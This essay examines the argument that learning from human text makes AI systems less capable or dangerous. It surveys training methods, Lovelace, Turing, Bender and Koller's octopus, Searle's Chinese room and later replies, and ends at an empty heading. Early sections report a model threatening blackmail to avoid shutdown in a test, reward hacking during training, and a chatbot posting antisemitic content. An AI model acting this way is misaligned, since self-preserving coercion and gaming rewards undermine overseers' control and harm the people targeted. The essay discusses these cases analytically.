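# Whether being trained on human-written data makes an AI system less capable or less dangerous

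## What the objection claims and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this mainly from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train it further to be an assistant that answers questions or an agent that operates software on someone's behalf. When such a system does something impressive or alarming, people often respond with the training-data objection, which is the inference that because the system learned the behaviour from its training data, it is less capable, less real or less dangerous than it seems.

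People who discuss the objection mostly take one of three positions. On the imitation view, learning from text yields the form of language without understanding, so nobody should read a model's outputs as thought or intent. On the irrelevance view, where a behaviour was learned does not determine what a system can do or how much harm it can cause. On the role-play view, a model's behaviour is best explained as acting out characters learned from text, though people who accept this disagree about how reassuring it is.

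As Nolan reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025), the model Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. Some readers object that the model only learned this from stories. They may well be right about the source. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But a literary source does not by itself make a threat less harmful. The objection needs a further claim, and people use at least four different ones, often without noticing that they have switched between them.

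### Four forms of the objection

One claim is that a language model can only recombine what it has seen. Taken literally, this rules out very little. A new proof recombines familiar steps of inference, and the blackmail threat combined an old plot with details from emails that Anthropic had invented for the test. To conclude that a model is less capable, the objector must also assume that the combinations it can produce fall short of the task in question. That is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. To conclude that the model is less dangerous, the objector must assume that the harm requires something nobody has written about, but people have written a great deal about fraud, extortion and sabotage.

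The claim that the model does not understand what it writes needs a different added premise, that the task or the harm requires understanding. If the lack of understanding affects performance, for example by making the model fail whenever a familiar problem is reworded, then tests can detect it, and the failures themselves are the evidence of a limitation. If it never affects performance, the claim may still be true and important, but it does not show that the system is less capable.

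Others accept that the model misbehaves but say it is only playing a part, like an actor who plays a poisoner and poisons no one. This argument assumes that the performance does no real harm, but a model that can send email or post in public can do real harm while playing a part. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how, in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler and posted antisemitic comments publicly on the social network X over some 16 hours. The claim is stronger as a criticism of laboratory tests. Sharan Maiya, a researcher whom Understanding AI interviewed, finds it unsurprising that a model misbehaves in a story that plainly builds towards misbehaviour. If such cues are rare outside the laboratory, these tests overstate how often the model will misbehave.

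The final claim, made most often about dangerous technical knowledge, is that everything the model knows was already public. This supports "less dangerous" only if information was never the obstacle, or if a person could find the right pages, combine them and adapt them to a particular case with very little effort. The first condition may hold for a harm that depends on scarce materials or practical skill. The claim is also not literally true of current systems. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists private datasets from third parties and material that experienced professionals created for training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws.

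### How training works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process of setting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

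$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token})$$

Suppose the text runs "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.22 if the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30, about ten times as much, if it gave 0.1. The software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

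The formula contains no term for truth or meaning, which is one reason to doubt that anything like understanding could come from it. It also doesn't restrict how a model arrives at good probabilities. Understanding AI gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A model that could follow the plot would give the right name a higher probability than one that relied on word statistics alone.

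OpenAI says the training data for GPT-6 Astra includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Some of the data is synthetic, generated by other models including the earlier GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists synthetic text. So even before any later training, "human-written data" is only roughly the right description. A defender of the objection can fairly answer that the models that wrote the synthetic text had learned from people, so the text still derives indirectly from human writing.

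Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is not much use for anything else. If the input is "What's the capital of France?", the model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant or agent.

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on examples. People write conversations in which an assistant answers well, and the model trains on them with the same kind of loss as before. At this point the model is still copying human writing, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of authors.

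In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In an early version from 2022, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank a model's responses, according to Understanding AI. Because people cannot rate millions of answers, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings and do the scoring. The ratings can also come from a model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another model, DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The DeepSeek team found that longer training against such scores could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, so the team used them only in the last 400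 of that training stage's 1,700 steps.

Mathematics and programming allow a stricter scorer. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run a piece of code against a set of tests, and nobody has to like the reasoning. The same DeepSeek paper describes an unusually pure case, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which the team skipped fine-tuning on examples and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For each question the model made 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer (and another for keeping to the required format), and the software converted the rewards into "advantages":

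$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and format doesn't affect the scores. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

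The model made roughly 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team gave it no worked solutions to copy during this stage. Its attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, which the team had not explicitly taught it to do.

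"Only trained on human text" is therefore no longer literally true of leading systems. DeepSeek's paper dates from January 2025, and the practice is now common. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The DeepSeek team's stated motive partly supports the objection, since the team argues that copying human demonstrations limits a model to the level of those demonstrations. An objector can accept all this and still ask where the initial 15.6% came from. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and R1-Zero owed its first successes to a base model that had already been through pretraining. This supports the weaker premise that a system's abilities start from human text, but that premise alone does not establish how far those abilities can develop beyond it.

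The training stages also make "it learned this from its training data" ambiguous. A behaviour may be caused by pretraining text, post-training, the prompt, or some combination. A threat drawn from science fiction and a trick discovered while the model was being trained to earn reward are both "learned in training", but only the threat fits the picture of a machine repeating the text it was trained on.

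### Capability, propensity and risk

A system's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to. Its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances without anyone telling it to. Risk is the expected harm from using the system, based on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Risk depends on the system's capability and propensity, what it has access to, who is using it, and what safeguards are in place.

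Newer Claude models illustrate how a model can be capable of harmful behavior without being inclined to it. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation that includes the blackmail scenario. These models can presumably still read an inbox and write a threat, but Anthropic trained them to respond differently. The score applies only to the scenarios in that evaluation.

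A model that is less inclined to misbehave may not be less dangerous, because people can still use it to do harm. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (behaviour that pursues ends the model's developers or users did not intend and would reject) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is also the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity capability, and the company considerably strengthened Astra's protections against both misuse and misalignment.

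These definitions help to sort the four claims. If recombination and lack of understanding matter, they should show up as limits on capability. The role-play claim is mostly about propensity, meaning which situations bring out which character and how often those situations arise. The claim about public knowledge compares the risk with a system to the risk without it, which is different from both capability and propensity. A very capable system could add little to some dangers and a great deal to others.

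### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The objection is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The modern claim that language models only recombine their training data is very nearly the same, with training data in place of orders. Lovelace was less dismissive than that line alone suggests. She also pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, provided that someone knew the series of operations. On her account, a machine that originated nothing could still produce results people did not already know, and she thought the value of such results might prove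 almost incalculable.

Turing (1950) gave several answers to Lovelace's objection. To the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Learning from others would disqualify most scholars too. To the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in calculating what they would do. He thought this complaint rested on the false assumption that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Working out consequences takes effort and can reveal things nobody had foreseen. Still, surprise is weak evidence of ability, since it depends so much on what the observer expected. Turing predicted that his critic would credit the surprise to a creative act in the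 observer's mind.

His remarks on learning are more persuasive. Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. A reward would make the events that led to it more likely to recur, and he defined these signals without assuming that the machine has feelings. He also saw that they would teach very slowly on their own, because the information they carry cannot exceed the number of signals given, so the machine would need some other form of instruction as well. Modern training is similar. Text supplies most of the instruction, and rewards refine what the model does with it. Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he thought this made Lovelace's formula look strange. R1-Zero is an example of this kind of learning, since the DeepSeek team knew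 how to check an answer to a competition problem but left the model to find its own way of reaching one.

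## The view that learning from text gives imitation without understanding

The imitation view rests on a distinction between the form of language and its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or the numbers that stand for tokens. Meaning links that form to something outside language. Proponents argue that pretraining supplies only form, so it can't teach a model the link. Some expect a system without understanding to fail at certain tasks, which is a testable prediction. Others grant that the system might answer every question perfectly and deny only that it understands its answers.

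### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the testable version its best-known statement ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the purposes people use expressions for:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intents, and each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ matches an expression with an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out which window the speaker wants open, using the words together with what they know of the situation and the speaker's state of mind. Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next, but Bender and Koller hold that even this must connect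 with the world, for instance by giving people a way to check whether a sentence is true. They argue that a system that learns only by predicting text gets too little information to learn either the intents or the conventional meanings.

To illustrate, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on either island, but it is good at statistics. By listening, it eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It also notices that some words occur in similar contexts and treats them as roughly interchangeable. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

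Whether A notices that O has replaced B depends on what she talks about. O can manage small talk, because the replies mostly just need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B gets on with it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build one. But B used to answer messages about nails and ropes with praise, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept this. In Bender and Koller's view, the reply makes sense to A only because she reads into it an intent that O does not have. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. To give a useful answer, O would have to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear and reason about how they would interact. O cannot do this, and A would have discovered the deception if she had survived,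 but the bear eats her.

Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not help O. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

Bender and Koller also give two examples that rely less on a story. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program outputs, and someone then asks it to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and someone asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller readily admit that these tests are ridiculous. A system that had learned what Java means would know how to run the program, and they argue that the task is impossible because of what the training data left out.

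Supporting evidence for this view comes from studies of children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned from a live speaker to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but did not learn this from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence about how children learn, but much weaker evidence about a language model, which works quite differently and is trained on trillions of words.

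### Two replies about meaning

Some critics reject the definition of meaning on which the argument depends. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) summarises a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that relations among concepts constitute meanings. On this account, knowing that coconuts grow on palms, have hard shells and contain milk is much of what it takes to know what "coconut" means, and language models clearly represent many such relations. Bender and Koller had anticipated a similar view. They accept that neural networks capture similarities between words, but call this a weak reflection of meaning that would not enable anyone to build a catapult. Both sides could agree on everything the octopus has learned and still disagree about whether to call it meaning, so an experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute.

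Lederman and Mahowald also describe work by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who start from semantic externalism, the dominant view in the philosophy of language since the 1980s. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, but people can still refer to him, partly because they belong to a community whose use of the name has the right causal connection to him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that whether a model's "Shakespeare" refers to the poet depends on whether the model belongs to that speech community. This is hard to decide, because a model learns the name from the community's writing but takes little part in the rest of the community's life.

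Even if the externalist reply succeeds, and O's word "coconut", learned from A and B, really does refer to coconuts, O still can't help with the bear. Under a theory of reference, the octopus's words can have meaning without the octopus being any more capable. The argument matters to the question of capability because it predicts that a system like O will fail.

### How the predictions have fared

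Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect its words to the world. They had some evidence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When other researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

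Bender and Koller also gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One completion advised punching the bear and running to the store, and another recommended placing the sticks over one's head. They then asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

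The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that even GPT-3, GPT-2's immediate successor, could solve school exam-style mathematics problems. DeepSeek's base model also solved some competition problems before reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero.

Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from the code on GitHub, because that code includes unit tests, which pair a program's input with its expected output. They add that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. The same concession seems to cover arithmetic, since people have written down many sums with their answers. If such text counts as partial grounding, meaning a link between words and what they are about, then real training text was never pure form, and the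 argument applies only to an idealised collection of text. If it doesn't count, then a system has learned to add without grounding.

Some failures on tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, fit the octopus story better. In one test that Keller and Eisenmann review, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to infer that the person expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. In many of his examples, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed to recognise that the person would now expect popcorn. Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to the model's poor grasp of the physical world. It had only read about transparent bags, and it often missed that people can see through them.

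This looks like a small version of O's trouble with coconuts. But when Pi and colleagues spelled out the implication in words, many of the errors disappeared, so text could supply the missing knowledge. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often current systems make similar ones. Keller and Eisenmann reject the idea that models merely memorise patterns, though they think the failures reveal real differences between human and machine cognition.

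The octopus argument does not strictly apply to today's leading systems. Bender and Koller limit it to models trained only to predict text, and they say a system might learn some meaning from text combined with images, from records of which exchanges succeeded, or from examples that people have labelled with the relations between sentences. Leading models now train on images as well as text, and then on ratings and automatic checks of their answers. A critic can reasonably doubt that a high rating teaches a model what a coconut is, but that would be a new argument about how much grounding is enough, and unlike the original, it would need evidence.

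Bender and Koller consider a possible counterexample from machine translation. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate bodies of text in two languages, with no paired examples. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their thesis. They answer that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. Someone could say the same about arithmetic, or about sensible advice on bears. This response is coherent, but it makes the argument less useful for showing that models are limited. Each time a model succeeds at a task, a defender can still claim that it lacks understanding only by conceding that the task didn't require it.

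### Perfect answers from an empty room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) granted from the start that a program could perform well. He argued against what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, although that isn't in the story.

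Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when other shapes come in. He doesn't know that the incoming batches include a story and questions about it, or that he is handing back answers. Searle stipulates that the rules and his skill in following them become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either. In his terms, it has syntax, the rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, the meaning of those symbols.

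According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think. His claim is about minds, not performance. In his thought experiment, people outside the room get a correct answer every time. The argument therefore can't be used to show that a model is unable to plan an attack or find a flaw in software, because Searle assumes that the system performs well.

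The best-known response is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the claim that the story focuses on the wrong agent. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and on this view the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised all of this and worked outdoors, the entire system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

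Defenders can say that the memorised program is a separate subsystem in the man's head, one that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that the man gives the right answers. By that standard, he says, his stomach might understand things too, since there is a level at which it processes information. The dispute remains open. A man could memorise a chess program as rules about strings of digits and win games without knowing that he was playing chess. Both sides would agree that he had won, but they would disagree about whether anything in him understood chess.

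Searle also considers putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera for eyes and limbs that let it walk around and hammer nails. He replies that he could sit inside the robot and shuffle symbols as before. He would not know that some symbols came from the camera or that others moved the legs, and he would understand no more than he did in the room. On his account the robot would have no intentions, though it could still injure someone with the hammer. Bender and Koller think a model could learn meaning if its training connected words to the world in the right way, whereas Searle thinks that no program is enough by itself, whatever its inputs. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he allows that other materials might produce understanding if they had the right causal powers.

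A year later the philosopher Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, and still only one of them might be intelligent. Block's example is a machine that looks up its replies in a list. A conversation of fixed length can go only so many sensible ways, so programmers could in principle list them all in advance. The machine would find the conversation so far in the list and produce the next line. It would pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, but Block thinks it obvious that the machine has no intelligence. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the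 nature of its internal processes.

A language model cannot be a very large version of Block's table, because nobody could build or store a table that big. If there were only 1,000 sensible remarks at each point, a conversation of 20 remarks could go in $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A system that copes with long, unfamiliar conversations must be using a more compact method, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it is. Block's example still shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence. But like Searle's room, it gives no reason to expect the conversation to be bad, and correct instructions for picking a lock would work even if they came from the table.

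### Models as libraries

In a newer form of the imitation view, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors describe large language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald quote a similar comparison by the writer Ted Chiang, who likens prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and then sampling from the text that follows them. They call their own version "bibliotechnism", which holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They acknowledge that denying models beliefs and intentions goes further than Gopnik's own position.

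Lederman and Mahowald think the account can answer the obvious objection that libraries don't write new sentences. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him because of its causal connection to the words the author wrote, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. They call this derivative meaning. A simple program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false, and perhaps nobody had ever written it, but it is meaningful because its words get their meaning from the people who used them and the program preserves the sentence's structure.

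A program that picked single words at random might also produce a sentence, but only by accident, as wind might blow sand into the shape of letters. Lederman and Mahowald place language models with the name-swapping program, because what the models produce depends on whether their training text is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the fact that models produce new text does not refute the library account. But this defence also makes the account less useful for dismissing what models can do, since it accepts that a "library" can produce long passages that nobody has written before.

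New names are a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described one "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Nobody in the training data had used the name for him, so it could not have inherited its reference from human writing. A sceptic might wonder whether the model had chosen anyone before it began the description. Their other example avoids that doubt, because a model first draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names the parts it has just created and uses those names to describe the picture.

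If the names do refer, a defender of the library account has to find some human intention that makes this possible. Human ratings during post-training might supply one, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could do the task too. The developers' intentions don't explain it, because two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and the user's intentions don't either, because the same prompt could in principle come from a random process.

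The remaining option is that the meaning of machine-generated text depends on its reader. In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tied that meaning to what an interpreter could come to know by reading the text. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option, but they offer a counterexample. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain", and did so only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn to forecast the weather from the croak, but the frog would not have used an English word. They claim only that defenders of a reader-centred theory have more work to do, not that such a theory must fail.

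Another solution is to accept that models have beliefs and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to apply. "The apple wants to reach the ground" fails because nobody can say independently when an apple wants something, whereas "She wants coffee" explains well why someone walks into a café. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will go on to write that Lu teaches students, does research and reads French. It is far easier to predict this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by doing calculations over its parameters. Interpretationists can then say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre.

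Lederman and Mahowald think the new names are some evidence for beliefs in this thin sense, but they are sceptical that models are conscious. They also have some sympathy for the simpler option of keeping the library account and denying that the invented names refer to anything. None of these positions is generally accepted. The outcome matters less for capability and danger than one might expect. As they point out, on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs, and few people fear them. A reader can also learn how to make a poison from a library, which has no beliefs.

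### What the parrots paper warned about

"Stochastic parrot", the phrase people use most often to dismiss language models, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They describe a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language it has seen, guided by probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning". They argue that its output seems coherent because of how people read. To interpret a text, readers form a picture of who wrote it, what that person believes and what they are trying to communicate. Readers do this even with strangers, and they can't easily stop when no person wrote the text.

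"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a system without understanding can still be dangerous, because readers take its fluent text for the considered words of a person or an organisation when nobody is accountable for it. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his Facebook post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The system did this without any hostile intent or any grasp of what an attack is.

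Bender and colleagues also worry about deliberate misuse. Earlier research had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and they point out that extremists could easily fill a message board with such text, so that potential recruits would feel surrounded by people who agreed with them. They add that a model can repeat and amplify prejudice in its training data, and that its output may then end up in the training data of later models. To the extent that they support the training-data objection's premise, that the model is repeating what it read, they use it to explain the harm.

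Researchers had found ways to extract personal information from language models. Bender and colleagues also argue that collecting this information and giving people another way to get it does harm even though it was already public on the internet. In their conclusion, they warn that applications designed to mimic humans believably carry a risk of "extreme harms".

On capability, the paper adopts Bender and Koller's position that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating form, so it also leaves unclear which tasks those are. Its account of danger doesn't depend on settling that question, but most of the harms it describes require a person to misread or misuse the text. This made sense in 2021, when language models mainly produced text for people to read. Companies have since connected them to email accounts and software tools, and a model that deletes a customer's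 files causes a loss even if nobody mistakes its output for a person's words.

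## The view that a system's origin does not settle what it can do

The irrelevance view is that where a system learned something doesn't establish what it can or can't do. On this view, the fact that a language model was trained to predict human text can't prove that its abilities are limited. People can hold this view without believing that language models understand anything. They rely on three arguments: that a low-level description of a system doesn't settle what it can do, that a training target differs from what a system learns in order to meet it, and that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The last argument proves less than its defenders sometimes claim.

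### Only hammers and strings

"It only predicts tokens" is an accurate description of a language model at one level, but it does not follow that the model lacks a particular ability. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the name "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that a system cannot model some ability of the mind "simply because its operations can be explained in less abstract and more deflationary terms". This reasoning must be flawed, because it would also imply that a piano, as a collection of hammers that strike strings, cannot produce harmony, and that a brain, as a collection of neurons that fire, cannot think.

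"Neurons firing" describes what the parts do but not how they are organised. Neurons fire during both long division and a seizure, so no one can tell from the description which is happening. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, calls this kind of dismissal too easy. A critic who insists that a model really does nothing but linear algebra should also admit that no computer really does linear algebra, because underneath there are only logic gates.

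In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) use the term "Justaism" for labeling models "just" something simple without specifying the critical capacity they are supposed to lack. One useful response is to ask critics to name a task they think a model can't do because it only predicts tokens, and then to test the model on that task.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to capture the systematic way people recombine ideas or succeed only by implementing a system of symbols and rules. Researchers later built a dataset called SCAN, which pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions and holds back some combinations for the test. The first networks did far worse on the combinations they hadn't seen. Since then, as Millière and Buckner report, many models based on the Transformer,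 the design behind today's language models, have reached good to perfect accuracy, some of them after changes to the design or the training data. A defender of the 1988 argument can still say that the successful networks must have implemented symbolic rules, but that objection accepts that the networks can do the task and disputes only how they do it.

Some low-level arguments are good. Millière and Buckner accept them when they come with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the task. A modest example is the difficulty models have had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. This fact about how the system works explains the failure. It also makes the failure weak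 evidence about the model's reasoning, since the problem lies mainly in how the model receives the word.

Klein observes that language models use language in ways strikingly similar to ours, and asks how they do it. His premise is that human language requires formats with more structure than a list. In "the dog that chased the cats barks", for instance, "barks" belongs with "dog" and not with the nearer word "cats", and a branching diagram shows this better than a row of words does. He then argues from the mathematics of the Transformer that it supports list-like formats at best, and concludes that models must use language by very different means from people, though not that they use it badly. The argument is serious, but it covers only simple Transformers, and Klein published it as a draft that he isn't entirely happy with.

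### The training target and the computation

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), thinks that people who dismiss models as token predictors confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or how a right answer leads to good grades, a good job and eventually children. A monk can even use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to decide on celibacy. Likewise, training adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts text well, but that doesn't mean its computation consists of thoughts about which token is likely to come next.

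Alexander's fuller account compares people and AI systems at several levels. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution supplied ways of learning from experience. He thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. In his comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. Both kinds of learning produce knowledge of the world because knowledge helps with prediction, as knowing about tigers helps a person predict what a tiger will do.

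His best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic who looked inside Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line. A separate feature for each possible count would take too many features, about a hundred for a line of a hundred characters, and a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. The researchers found that Claude places the counts along a spiral curve in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating the curve.

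This is good evidence against the idea that the model merely looks up how often a line break follows the last token. It is much weaker evidence for Alexander's larger claim that on the inside a model's work looks like "good, normal thinking", because predicting line breaks is a narrow task. The argument about levels doesn't establish the larger claim either. If a training target doesn't dictate what a system computes, it doesn't guarantee that the computation is sophisticated. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep neural networks memorised randomly assigned labels for huge numbers of items, where there was no rule to find. Researchers have to examine a trained system to find out whether training for prediction has produced a working model of the world, a huge store of memorised answers, or some of each.

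"Next-token prediction" is also a slightly misleading name for what the training encourages. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the results a Transformer computes at one position in a text remain available at later positions. Training therefore shapes those results to help with later predictions too, even if the immediate prediction is somewhat worse.

Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off", because reproduction is the target of the outer process, while the proper counterpart of next-token prediction is whatever process trains an individual brain. His argument therefore depends much more on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain works that is far less secure than natural selection. He supports it mainly with a description from Wikipedia and the remark that neuroscientists increasingly regard it as a key principle. If the theory is false,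 or true of only part of what brains do, his claim that people are predictors too fails. The distinction between levels would still hold, because it needs only one clear case of a creature whose abilities go beyond what the process that shaped it was selecting for, and human mathematics is such a case whatever the right theory of learning.

The differences between text and sensory data are harder to dismiss. Someone who misjudges a tiger gets bitten, and someone who is unsure can look again. During pretraining, a model gets only what people chose to write down and can't check any of it. Alexander mentions this issue but defers discussing it. He concedes that humans and models will differ in ways that may matter, because they learned to predict different things. So a system's history can leave it with weaknesses, and GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent popcorn bag looks like one of them.

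*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) has a more carefully documented case. It traces a failure at planning to the training method, not to the Transformer design that other critics had blamed. Part of the diagnosis is that the model always receives the correct preceding text in training but has to build on its own output in use. Even this limit isn't general. The paper also discusses earlier work suggesting that next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable tasks with many steps once the training text spells out the steps.

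### Why predicting can be harder than writing

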